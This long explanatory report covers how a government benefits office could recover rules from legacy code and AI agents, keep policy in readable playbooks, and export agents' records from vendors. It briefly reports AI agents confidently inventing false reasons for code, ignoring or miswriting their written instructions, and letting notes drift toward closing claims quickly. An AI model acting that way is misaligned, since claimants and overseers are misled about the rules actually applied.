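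Only three of the 11 systems had complete modernisation plans. By 2025, agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten systems that GAO singled out in its previous review, in 2019, and the other seven were between 23 and 59 years old, according to FedScoop. The government spends more than $100 billion on IT each year, and about 80 percent of that goes to running and maintaining existing IT, according to GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025).

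These figures cover languages, security, equipment and plans, not how many of the systems lack a written list of rules. Code of any age can be well documented or undocumented. But if an agency relies on a few specialists to read its code, it could lose any undocumented rules when those specialists retire.

### Getting the rules back out

Programmers call the recovery work business-rule extraction. An analyst doing it by hand starts with a result that matters, such as a refusal, and works backwards to everything that affects it. In the invented fragment, line 50 depends on the limit, which comes from line 30, and the income, which comes from lines 40, 20 and 10. In a real program, the analyst would also skip hundreds of lines that only move data or arrange text on a screen.

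The analyst then writes each rule as a sentence, looks for the law behind it, and applies the sentences to old claims. If the answer differs from the system's, a rule is wrong or missing. An analyst who had overlooked line 20 would soon find the mistake if the old claims included one from region 7.

A person can work through five lines of code in a few minutes. Reading the 30 million lines of ISIS at five seconds a line would take nearly 42,000 hours, or about a year's work for 21 people, not including the time needed to write down the rules.

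A language model can produce the first draft much faster. The office gives it a program, the definitions of the data fields and any related programs, and asks it to list every rule in plain language with the line numbers where each rule appears. The line numbers are essential because they let a person check the draft without searching the code for each rule.

The most common danger is missing context. If line 20 were in a separate program that the office forgot to give the model, the model's description of the income test would be wrong for everyone in region 7, even if it was clear and well organised. The model may also misread a condition or merge two similar rules into one.

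Services Australia has tried extraction on a large scale. In 2016 it began working on ways to get the rules out of ISIS, and it came to see automated analysis of the source code as the most practical one. In late 2019 it outsourced that analysis as part of a contract for a new calculation engine. A trial in 2022 showed that the new engine could not assess age pensions accurately, and in 2023 the agency stopped trying to retire ISIS.

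The engine may have failed for reasons unrelated to the extraction, and current AI models read code far better than the tools available in 2019. But the trial still shows why an agency should keep the old system running until it has tested the recovered rules against that system. Without ISIS, the agency could have started paying millions of people the wrong amount before it noticed the error.

### What a small error rate could mean

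If a model's rules matched an expert's 93 times out of 100, and the hypothetical benefits office had 5,000 rules in its software, about 350 of the model's rules would be wrong or missing. The effect on claimants could vary greatly depending on which rules those were.

If the errors fell at random and each claim used 20 rules, about 77 percent of claims would use at least one faulty rule (1 − 0.93^20), although many of the errors would not change the result. If instead all 350 faulty rules were rarely used, each in one claim in 10,000, they would affect at most 8,750 of the office's 250,000 claims a year.

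The second case is more likely after a round of checking, since reviewers soon notice a mistake in a rule that applies to almost everybody. But rare rules often protect people in unusual circumstances, like the cancer patients in Colorado, and one of those people could lose everything while the office's average accuracy barely changed.

An office should therefore have a person check every extracted rule before examiners rely on it. Checking 5,000 rules at an hour each would take 30 people a little over four weeks. That fits within a 90-day handover, but those 30 people would have to understand both the law and the code, and the office would also want them to train its new examiners.

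Some disagreements between the model and the expert may be the expert's mistakes. Running both versions on the same old claims would settle most of these disagreements, because the system's own results show which version describes the code correctly.

### What the code leaves out

Even a perfect extraction recovers only what the code does. For three lines of the invented fragment, a successor would still need to know the following:

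| Line | What extraction recovers | What the successor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Subtract $25 from income in region 7 | That it corrected a fault that ended in 2006 |
| 30 | Apply a higher limit to people who first claimed before July 1998 | Which law protects them, and whether it is still in force |
| 40 | Round income down to the nearest dollar | That no law requires it, so a manager could change it |

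A language model can make this problem worse if the office asks it why a line of code exists. It might give a plausible but false reason, such as higher living costs in region 7. The office should require it to cite a statute, memo or release note for each reason, and to write "unknown" when it finds none.

The code doesn't show whether a rule is lawful, either. If Services Australia had extracted its rules perfectly in 2015, the list would have included an instruction to ignore the superannuation of some people who transferred from other benefits. A similar list in Colorado would have included the question about beggars. New staff who followed such a list would have repeated the errors by hand, and with more confidence because the list would have looked like official policy.

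Lawyers would therefore have to compare each recovered rule with the statute before anyone used it. They would find no authority for line 20. The office would then have to decide whether to stop subtracting the $25 immediately, which would take benefits away from some people in region 7, and whether to reclaim past overpayments from them. An accountable official should make those decisions, and neither the analyst nor the model should preempt them by quietly leaving the line off the list.

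### Whether to write the rules down twice

Programmers reasonably object to keeping a separate rulebook. Code always matches what the system does, while a document starts to go out of date with the next release, and a wrong manual can mislead people more than a missing one. The records that Services Australia filed by release show how easily documentation becomes useless even when staff produce it.

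The answer is to store each rule with a plain sentence describing it, its legal authority, its date and a few examples with answers worked out by hand. Software can rerun those examples whenever the code changes and flag any that no longer give the right answer. New examiners could also practise on them. This takes little work for a new rule, but adding the same material to 40 years of old rules requires the same extraction work as before.

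In a hand-back, it makes sense for people to take back the judgements, such as whether a shop job shows that someone can work, and leave the arithmetic to an ordinary calculator program whose rules they can read. At half an hour each, calculating every Australian age pension once by hand would occupy nearly 670 people for a year, and they would make more slips than a computer. Enough people should still be able to recalculate a sample by hand, so that another error like the one in 2010 does not last 12 years.

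An analyst can read old code line by line, eventually find that line 20 treats region 7 differently, and delete it without disturbing the rest. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If training had given that system a bias towards region 7, there would be no line to find or delete. Staff could detect the bias only through changed-fact tests, and only while they still had the model.

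## Can working knowledge be kept outside the model's weights?

The self-taught system belonged to Wisconsin's unemployment agency, which had a backlog of 770,000 claims even after the state hired more than 1,300 people. Ho and colleagues report that Wisconsin worked with Google to train a model on four million claims that people had already decided. The model scored claims the agency had put on hold because it could not immediately verify eligibility. It either released the hold, so the claimant got paid, or left the claim for an employee. The backlog was gone in a month, and the head of the unemployment division said the model had made "no mistakes".

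State auditors projected weekly error rates between 5.5 and 26.8 percent over the tool's six months of use. Human decisions may have been no better. About 30 percent of them are faulted under a federal quality measure, though it also counts flaws such as poor explanations. The agency had tested the model's accuracy only at the start. It rejected the auditors' call for regular checks, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model.

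The bigger problem for a hand-back was that the model's working rule for when a doubtful claim was safe to pay existed only in its weights. Wisconsin's statutes were in print, but an employee would have had to read four million old claims to learn that rule.

### Training a policy in, or writing it down

An office can train a policy into a model's weights or keep it in text or code that the model consults as it works. Software that checks online messages for harmful content can work either way. Traditional versions learn from thousands of labelled examples and usually have to be retrained when the policy changes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The newer models described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* read a written policy each time they run, so the developer can change the policy by editing a document.

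The benefits office has the same choice about old medical examinations. It could train its agents on 10,000 claims in which officials discounted old examinations, or it could write "discount an examination more than 12 months old" in the standing instructions. The agents might make nearly identical decisions either way, but only the second method leaves a written rule that an examiner can read once the agents are no longer in use.

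No agent works from text alone, because it needs training to understand the text. The practical aim is to keep the office's own policy outside the weights, and there are several ways to do it.

### Manuals that the agent searches

The simplest way to keep working knowledge outside the weights is retrieval, in which the model uses a manual that staff can also read. Software splits the manual into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a claim raises a question, the software finds the closest passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

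Retrieval often finds part of the answer and misses the rest. In *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University's Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute gave GPT-4o the manuals for food stamps and Medicaid in several states. Its answers about food stamps averaged more than 4 out of 5 for accuracy in all six states, but between 1.7 and 3.2 for completeness. When asked who qualifies in Georgia, it began with an age range of 53 to 59, which wrongly implied that younger people could not get food stamps.

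GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones can read far more text at once. That helps when a rule is spread over three chapters, but not when the office has left a chapter out of the collection.

If the office records which passages its agents retrieve for each claim, staff could also find out which 50 pages of the manual come up most often. A list of those pages would be useful to new examiners because the manuals can be long. California's food stamp manual, for example, has 1,395 pages.

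### Rules that run as code

Some rules work better as a program. In an approach called rules as code, a government publishes an official version of its rules that computers can apply directly. For example, an AI agent finds a claimant's wages in the file and passes them to the program, which applies the income limit. Human examiners can follow the program too if each rule has a plain sentence explaining it and a citation to its legal authority.

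The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute also tested whether AI could help write such rules. They gave GPT-4o a blank template of food stamp rules to fill in for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got none of the income and asset limits right when working from its training alone, but got nearly everything right when given passages from the manuals.

Turning a policy into a working program was harder. The program had to determine who must register for work under Georgia's food stamp rules. With brief instructions, GPT-4o wrote a program that gave wrong answers, and with detailed instructions it wrote a partly correct one. When the researchers split the job into a summary, an outline and then the code, the program did not run.

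Today's models write much better code, so the main worry now is a program that runs but misapplies the law, which is harder to notice than one that fails to run. The researchers had no test cases written by policy experts, and an office would need some.

Code works well for income limits and deadlines, but not for "good cause" for late evidence, because someone still has to judge whether a broken-down car counts. If the office makes that judgement a yes-or-no field in the program, the agent has to decide which answer to enter, and the policy it uses to decide is again in the model's weights.

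### Playbooks

For judgements like that, an office can write a playbook. One common format, which AI developers call a skill, is a folder of written instructions and sometimes examples or small programs. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had prepared. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent across all tasks, and from 40.5 to 53 percent on the 14 office tasks.

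Compact and standard-length instructions, called skills, raised success by 19 to 21.5 percentage points, while comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7 points. On 13 of the tasks, skills made the results worse. Some of the skills that did so prescribed one elaborate procedure without saying when a simpler one would do.

This creates a conflict for an office that may want the work back. Its agents do best with a few focused pages, but new examiners also need the rules that come up once a year. An office that edits its playbook only to improve the agents' scores will tend to cut those rules. The office should keep them in a separate reference that the agents open when they need it.

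A playbook can also remain useful after the model that used it is replaced. In *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), playbooks called skills, developed with GPT-4o, also improved the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from another company. *SkillEval* (2026) describes a way to score such playbooks for specific weaknesses, and revising the weak parts raised success rates. Both studies tested AI agents, so neither establishes that a person could work from the same playbooks.

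Agents are not always good at writing their own instructions. When Li and colleagues had three agents write instructions, called skills, before starting a task, all three did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written, and sometimes it wrote incorrect instructions with confidence.

### Notes from experience

Agents do better when they write down what they learned from finished work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, built a system that improves by editing a readable playbook while the model's weights stay the same. The model attempts a task, reviews the attempt for lessons, and adds those lessons to the playbook as short separate entries. Each entry includes a count of how often it was helpful and how often it was misleading.

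Playbooks written with the correct answers available raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4 percent on a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, and from 69.1 to 81.9 percent on two tests of financial analysis. Without the answers, the score on the app tasks still reached 57.2 percent, because the agent could see whether its code had worked.

In an earlier method, the model rewrote all its notes at every step. At one step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model had scored with no notes. An office should therefore have its agents add and correct individual entries, and keep every old version.

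Notes can also go wrong when the agent can't tell whether it succeeded. When an agent labelling items in financial filings took notes without seeing the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent. The benefits office would have this problem all the time, because nobody appeals against a mistaken approval and an appeal against a refusal may take months. The agents would get quick feedback only on how fast claims closed, so their notes could fill up with ways to close claims quickly. An official who knows the law should approve each entry before the agents rely on it.

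If that happened, the notes could be very good training material. The 18,282-token playbook would be roughly 14,000 words, which a new examiner could read in a little over an hour.

### When the model doesn't follow the text

Agents may not act on their playbook, even if it is excellent. Li and colleagues found that some agents acknowledged the written instructions but then did not use them. The benefits office's instructions did not mention short spells of work, yet the decision on the warehouse worker's claim depended on two weeks' work in a cousin's shop.

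Gaps in the text are especially risky because the model fills them from its training. Without the manuals, GPT-4o almost always gave the correct rule for requirements that are the same nationwide, such as work requirements, but failed on limits that vary by state. A model that can't find a state's unusual exemption may therefore apply the rule most other states use, and a reviewer may not notice because the answer will look normal. Supplying documents does not remove the risk. GPT-4o got the length of Georgia's benefit periods wrong because the relevant passage was missing from the collection, and it answered as if the passages it had were enough.

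An office can test whether its agents use the written rules by changing a rule instead of the claims. It could take 100 old claims with medical examinations between six and 12 months old, and change the limit in a copy of the instructions from 12 months to six. If the agents decide nearly all the claims as before, either the limit seldom matters or the agents are not using the written version. As a second check, the office could delete the rule. If the agents still treat old examinations as they did, they are relying on something a successor will not find in the instructions.

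### Copying a model into a simpler one

An office whose agents have already learned a policy through training can try to get it back out. One method is to train a small, readable model to imitate the large one. The office turns several thousand claims into lists of facts and records what the agents decided. Software then looks for the yes-or-no questions that best separate the approvals from the refusals. The result might be this invented decision tree:

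```
Has the claimant worked in the past three months?
  yes: refuse
  no:  Do all the doctors say the claimant cannot work?
         yes: approve
         no:  Is the newest examination less than 12 months old?
                yes: approve
                no:  refuse
```

An examiner could learn this tree in a minute, and its first line shows the habit that decided the warehouse worker's claim. But the software could find that habit only if somebody had included recent work in the list of facts. The tree could also mislead, because people who have worked recently may have milder injuries, and the agents may be responding to the injuries instead. Changed-fact tests on real claims would show which of the two affects the agents' decisions.

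People usually judge such a tree by how often it matches the agents on claims not used to build it, but this can be misleading. If the agents approve 60 percent of claims, a tree that approves every claim will match them 60 percent of the time. If 5 percent of claims are borderline, a tree could match the agents on 95 percent of claims and be wrong about every borderline one. Adding questions improves the match but soon makes the tree unreadable, since a tree with ten questions in a row can have 1,024 endings.

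### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers in a field called interpretability can also look for knowledge inside the network itself. One of its best subjects is AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts had counterparts inside it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

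As the network evaluates a chess position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. They then compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred (z⁺) with a sequence it had considered and rejected (z⁻), and looked for the simplest v that scored the preferred sequence at least as high at every step t:

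> minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small removes irrelevant detail. The condition is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero chose moves to avoid.

The researchers tested whether each candidate could help an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves, and this screening removed 97.6 percent of them. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because human games already seemed to contain them.

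The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
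| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four people's combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Because there were only four people and no comparison group, some of the gain could have come from practice, easier puzzles or a general readiness to look for strange moves. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. That standard is reasonable in chess, where the program is stronger than any person, but not in a benefits office, where the agents may be wrong about the law.

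Still, the study is good evidence that people can acquire knowledge that existed only in a network's weights, but much weaker evidence that anyone can write that knowledge down. The method produces no verbal description of a concept, and the researchers warned that their own descriptions might not capture the full idea. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as trainee examiners would learn from a well-chosen set of old claims.

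An office would also find the method hard to copy. It requires access to the network's internal numbers, which the vendor of a commercial model may not provide. It also depends on AlphaZero's record of the moves it considered and rejected, and an agent deciding a claim does not normally produce such an orderly record.

### A test with only the files

The direct way to find out whether an office's knowledge is outside the weights is to have people work without the model. Suppose the benefits office draws 500 past claims at random and removes the agents' decisions and notes on them. Twenty employees then decide the claims using the manual, the coded rules and the playbook, but not the agents. At five claims a day each, this takes them a week. In this example, both the agents and the staff approve 70 percent of the claims:

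| | Staff approve | Staff refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agents approved | 325 | 25 |
| Agents refused | 25 | 125 |

They agree on 450 of the 500 claims, or 90 percent. But some of that agreement would occur by luck. If each side approved 70 percent of claims at random, both would approve 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7) and both would refuse 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58 percent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

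> κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.76

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The staff therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. With 500 claims, the margin of error is roughly 0.06 either way.

Whether 0.76 is good depends on how well people agree with one another. The office should give the same claims and files to a second group of 20. If the two groups also agree at about 0.76, the gap between staff and agents may be just normal variation between people. If they agree at 0.95, people are consistently learning a policy from the files that differs from the agents'. A third group working only from the statute would show how much the files add.

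Kappa measures agreement, so the office still has to find out who was right in each of the 50 disagreements. Experienced officials should decide those claims without knowing which side gave which answer. Sometimes the agents will have made a mistake, and staff will have reached the correct result from the files. Sometimes an employee will have misread a report, or both outcomes will be lawful. Only the remaining cases, where the agents correctly applied something that the files omit, reveal missing knowledge. The officials should also check some of the agreements, because an error in the manual could lead staff and agents to the same wrong answer.

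The random draw would contain only about 25 borderline claims, too few to move the overall figure much, so the office should also test a set of difficult claims and report that result separately. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all decisions are the same. If both sides approved 95 percent of claims, chance agreement would be 90.5 percent, and the same 90 percent agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero.

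A cheaper rehearsal is to give the files to a model from another company. If it can't reproduce the agents' decisions, the files probably lack something that people would also need. Success would be weaker evidence that the files are complete, because the second model may have been trained on similar data and may fill gaps in the files the same way the agents do.

### What readable knowledge costs

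The evidence so far mostly suggests that keeping policy in text does not make the agents worse at their work. The playbooks in the experiments by Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues raised performance considerably. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, small models that read written policies were better than the much larger GPT-5 at applying several policies at once. But OpenAI acknowledges that models trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, according to the news site TechInformed. Reading the policy every time also takes more computing power and time.

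Neither drawback matters much to an office that takes weeks to decide a claim. Software can also store text that an agent reads repeatedly and reuse it cheaply. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, this cut the cost of the model's input text by 82.6 percent.

Keeping policy outside the model's weights would be harder to justify if it made agents less accurate. If agents trained on the policy decided 97 percent of claims correctly, and agents that read it decided 95 percent correctly, an office handling 250,000 claims a year would make 5,000 more wrong decisions with the agents that read it. Claimants would face those extra errors every year, while the work might never be handed back to people. An office that found a gap that large could reasonably choose the trained agents, provided it knew this would also make the work harder to take back.

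Before choosing, the office should run both versions on the same claims and have officials examine the ones where they differ. In some, the trained version will have picked up a sensible distinction that nobody had written down, such as treating a trial week at work differently from a steady job. The office can add that distinction to the playbook, which narrows the gap between the two versions. In others, the trained version will have copied a bad habit from old decisions, which officials can leave out of the playbook. Wisconsin could likewise have used the model to find patterns in how its staff had decided its four million claims, then asked experienced staff which patterns were lawful.

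## Will the records stay readable and in government hands?

Playbooks, coded rules and old claims are useful to new staff only if the office can still read them after the agents have gone. It may be unable to if a vendor holds the only copy, an export left out part of the record, the software that opens the record no longer works, or the material that explained it has disappeared.

### Records on a vendor's platform

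The National Archives treats information that a contractor creates on an agency's behalf as made by the agency. Federal records regulations require the contract to specify that the government owns the records, and to provide for delivery of those needed to document the work. Electronic data has to come with enough technical documentation for the agency to understand and use it. Even if the agency owns a record on a vendor's server, it has to get a copy before the vendor deletes it.

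Messaging apps have already made it harder to keep records in government hands. Under the National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* (2025), a message about agency business is a federal record even if an employee sent it from a personal Signal account. The employee must copy the message to an official account when sending it or forward it there within 20 days. An app that deletes messages automatically may put the agency in breach if employees can't save the records first. The National Archives acknowledges that judging each message separately isn't always feasible, and points agencies to software that captures all of them.

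Its AI memorandum, issued 15 months later, is less strict about material that stays on a vendor's platform. A text message between two examiners about the warehouse worker's claim would therefore be a federal record wherever it was stored, but an exchange between two agents about the same claim might not be if it stayed on the vendor's platform. The office should treat both the same way and copy the agents' notes to its own system as they are written, because it may not be able to find them later. Ramsden and Loring (2026) warn in *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* that much of what AI tools create is designed to disappear, or survives somewhere the organisation did not expect.

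### The Australian tax returns

In July 2021 a 20-year-old program called STAC stopped retrieving Australian tax returns from 1990 to 1996. The people who most needed the returns were survivors of childhood abuse, who use old income records to prove how much the abuse reduced their earnings. According to iTnews' *ATO retrieval software bug leads to lost tax docs*, the Australian Taxation Office told lawyers for more than 700 survivors that it could no longer supply copies.

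Staff tried to work around the fault by taking figures from several tables in a data warehouse, a large database that gathers information from other systems, and reassembling each return so that STAC could display it. Some fields were incomplete, and developers asked whether they should issue copies with details missing. By February 2022 they had fixed everything they could. The tax office had set aside 1,400 requests in one six-month period because of the problem, and it stopped offering to find tax documents from before 1997.

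Nobody could open the returns because the program had failed, and staff couldn't rebuild them from the warehouse because some of the data was missing. The missing data was the more serious problem, since a programmer can replace a retrieval tool but not a missing figure. It was probably also avoidable. A lawyer who had often requested these documents said there had been no trouble getting them before. While STAC still worked, staff could have rebuilt a few hundred returns from the warehouse and compared them with STAC's versions to find which fields were missing.

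The tax office had no legal duty to keep the returns retrievable for so long, since the required period is five years after the last action on a file. A spokesperson said that old data can be costly to maintain and that the office weighs the cost against public demand. That policy is reasonable for a tax collector, but a retention period based on one use of a record can be too short for another. A benefits office that reviews disability awards after ten years, for example, needs the original claims to stay readable for at least that long.

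### The fire in Daejeon

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon, and 709 government systems stopped. The fire destroyed G-Drive, an online drive with no backup where officials kept their working files. It had 125,000 users and held about 858 terabytes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

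State auditors later found that the data centre had left G-Drive out of its backups because the files were large and unstructured, as Kim (김, 2026) reports in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*. The centre also kept the backups for 237 of the 709 systems in the same computer room as the originals.

The interior ministry believed that final reports and approved documents were safe in a separate system called Onnara. But the Ministry of Personnel Management had kept all its work on G-Drive, so its staff had to piece files together from emails, printouts, official documents and whatever they had saved on their own computers in the previous month.

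An official who opened a surviving report in Onnara could see what the ministry had decided, but might have lost the drafts, figures and correspondence behind the decision. The benefits office would be in the same position if it kept its refusal letters but lost the agents' notes. Agents' logs and notes are also unstructured, like the material the Korean centre chose not to copy, although the office's would take up far less space than G-Drive did.

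*AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, gives the costs of two kinds of protection planned for 2026. Copying the data of 121 systems, so that staff could rebuild them on other servers, would cost 94 billion won in total, or about $580,000 per system. Running 13 systems at two sites simultaneously would cost 212 billion won, or about $12 million per system. The cheaper kind is enough to save records, since a successor can wait a few days for an old file. The data centre first estimated the fire's damage at 59.7 billion won, but auditors, who included social costs, put it at 351.1 billion, or about $261 million (The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026)).

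### What vendors must hand over

The main American rule on leaving an AI vendor is the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, according to the National Law Review, and older contracts that an agency extends after that date. These contracts must contain terms against vendor lock-in, the risk that changing supplier becomes too expensive. The terms can provide for moving data and models elsewhere, transferring the vendor's knowledge, and giving the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract.

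As soon as an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should work with the vendor to carry out those terms. The two sides should agree on the data's format and usability, what could end the agency's access, and a plan for any transfers. But the memorandum sets no minimum list of data and no deadline. An office that signed a vague contract in 2026 could have very few terms to carry out in 2030.

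The memorandum also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use. If the benefits office hired a company to process claims and the company decided to use agents, these protections would not apply. The office would have to rely on the general records regulations, which at least cover the records needed to document the company's work.

The EU's Data Act is much more specific. It gives customers of cloud services the right to move all their "exportable data" to another provider or to their own computers. Moving data to its own computers suits an office handing work back to people, because the office doesn't need to have chosen another AI. The process starts with a notice period of up to two months (Article 25, as published by DATUREX). The provider then has at most 30 days to complete the move, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter VI*).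 After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data (Article 25, DATUREX). The data must arrive in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format (Mondaq).

A provider that can't meet the 30-day deadline for technical reasons can take up to seven months to complete the move, but must notify the customer within 14 days, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The customer can also extend the period once. This helps an office that is leaving on good terms, but is of little use to one that distrusts its agents, because an extension keeps them running.

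The act has two exceptions that could hurt a benefits office. Providers may withhold data about the internal workings of their service to protect trade secrets, as long as this does not impede or delay the customer's switch. A vendor might withhold the messages agents use to pass work to each other on these grounds, although a new examiner could learn a lot from them. The switching right also does not cover a service if many of its main features are custom-built for one customer and not sold widely (DLA Piper, 2025). An agent system designed around one country's disability law could easily fall outside the right for this reason. Customers may also have to pay a proportionate penalty for leaving early, according to Deloitte Legal.

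The National Archives' transfer rules mainly preserve records of historical value. Agencies must hand over permanent records on the scheduled date, a rule repeated in the National Archives' *AC 03.2026* (2026). The archive publishes lists of the file formats it accepts, and in September 2025 it sent agencies guidance on formats for case files (*Federal Records Management*). Most benefit claims would probably be temporary records, which stay with the agency until it destroys them. If those records must outlast the system that holds them, the regulations on electronic records require the agency to plan a move to a new system before it retires the old one.

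| Rule | What must come out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Federal records regulations | Records that document the contractor's work, with the technical documentation needed to use them | As the contract provides |
| National Archives transfer rules | Permanent records only | On the date in the records schedule |
| M-25-22 | Whatever the contract specifies | No deadline, but planning should start once the agency decides not to extend |
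| EU Data Act | All exportable data | Normally within three months of the customer's notice |

### What an AI agent leaves on the platform

None of these rules was written with an AI agent's working material in mind. Some of that material is much easier to take away than the rest. The table assumes a typical commercial platform. Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a customer's own examples.

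| Material | Can the office export it? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Usually, though the vendor may hold back the model's full reasoning | Yes, but slowly |
| Agents' notes | Yes, if the platform has not already deleted them | Yes |
| Search index | Sometimes, but it works only with the model that built it | No |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes, except for bought data that must go back to the seller | Yes, one example at a time |
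| Configuration | The instructions, yes; other settings only in the vendor's own terms | The instructions, yes; other settings only with a key |

Some vendors show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the office's logs may lack the full version, which tends to be more candid than the final answers. The office should find out before signing the contract whether it can get the full version, because a vendor is unlikely to offer it to a customer who is leaving.

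The search index stores each passage of the manual as a list of numbers. The list for the passage on old medical examinations might begin 0.21, −0.07, 0.88. A person couldn't read this list, and a new model couldn't use it because each model turns the same passage into different numbers. Losing the index does little harm if the office has the passages themselves, since software can quickly build a new index from them. But the logs may record only that an agent consulted "passage 4812" before refusing a claim. To find out which rule that was, an examiner needs the old numbering and the text as it stood on that day.

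If the office fine-tuned its agents on 10,000 claims that experienced officials had decided, trainees can study those claims as examples of human decisions. The claims are copies of the office's own records, but data that an agency bought on condition of returning it to the vendor after training is probably not a federal record, according to the National Archives. An office that mixed the two should label each, or it may have trouble separating them when the contract ends.

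Configuration includes the standing instructions, which a person can read, and settings such as which agent may send a letter or approve a payment. A setting might be just "role 3, tool 12, allow". With a key to the codes, examiners might learn from that line that payments above a certain amount need a supervisor.

### Getting 40,000 open cases out

Suppose the benefits office ends its contract and asks the vendor for all 40,000 open cases in usable form. The vendor sends a file for each claim, and one of them (invented, like the rest of the exercise) looks like this:

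```
claim      40172
status     7
documents  store-2/9f3e, store-2/a411
note       (empty)
next       retry queue 3
updated    1780392600
```

This record is structured and machine-readable, so it might satisfy the Data Act's rule on format, but an examiner could do almost nothing with it. Status 7 means that the claim is waiting for a hospital report, but only the vendor's software contains the list of codes. The two documents are given as addresses in the vendor's storage, and those addresses will stop working when the account closes. Retry queue 3 is a list that only the agents use. The last line is a time in seconds since the start of 1970, and it means 9:30 a.m. Greenwich time on 2 June 2026.

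A usable version would have the two medical letters attached and a note such as "Waiting for a hospital report, requested on 2 June. If it has not arrived by 2 July, write to the claimant." The agents could write a note like this for every open claim before they stop. Without it, the examiners would again spend half an hour on each file finding out where the claim stood.

The office also has to count the documents it receives. If each of the 40,000 claims has five documents, there should be 200,000. A vendor that delivered 99 percent of them would have left out 2,000, and if each missing document came from a different claim, 5 percent of the claims would be incomplete. The office should therefore check the number of documents for each claim and open a sample to make sure they aren't blank or cut off.

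The exported records would go out of date because the agents keep working during the export. They decide 1,000 claims per working day, so after a month about 21,000 of the original 40,000 would be closed and a similar number of new ones would have arrived. The office needs a full trial export early on and a final one after the agents stop.

Between the two, a few examiners should try working on 200 claims from the trial export, using computers that can't reach the vendor's platform. For each claim, they write down what has arrived, what is missing and what to do next, and the office compares their answers with the live system. At half an hour a claim, this takes 100 hours. For each failure, the office can request what it needs, such as a list of status codes, while the vendor is still under contract. The checks have to be finished before the retrieval period ends, because the Data Act then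 requires the provider to erase the data, as Taylor Wessing explains.

No agency appears to have published a timed export of an AI agent's open cases. Real figures do exist for the recovery in Daejeon, though that was a harsher test. Staff had restored 693 systems on site after 49 days, and they needed 95 days to finish moving the other 16 to a centre in Daegu. A data centre official told the committee that many systems had no up-to-date duplicate, so staff had to restore backups by hand and wait for new equipment. The centre had also set no order of priority, and 12 of the 58 most urgent systems took more than three weeks to restore (Financial News' *BAI* (2026)). The government budgeted 19.6 billion won, including cloud fees, to move 15 systems to Daegu, or nearly $1 million per system.

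A cooperative vendor with working servers should be much faster than that. But an office that has never tried an export has no good reason to assume it could finish one within 90 days.

### Keeping the files readable

Getting the files out solves the problem only for a while, since software keeps changing. Archivists have several ways to deal with this. The simplest is to use open formats, which have public specifications that anyone can use to write software. Plain text is the safest choice for notes and logs. Tables can go into comma-separated files, and letters into an archival version of PDF that contains its own fonts. Each table needs a page in the same folder explaining its columns and codes.

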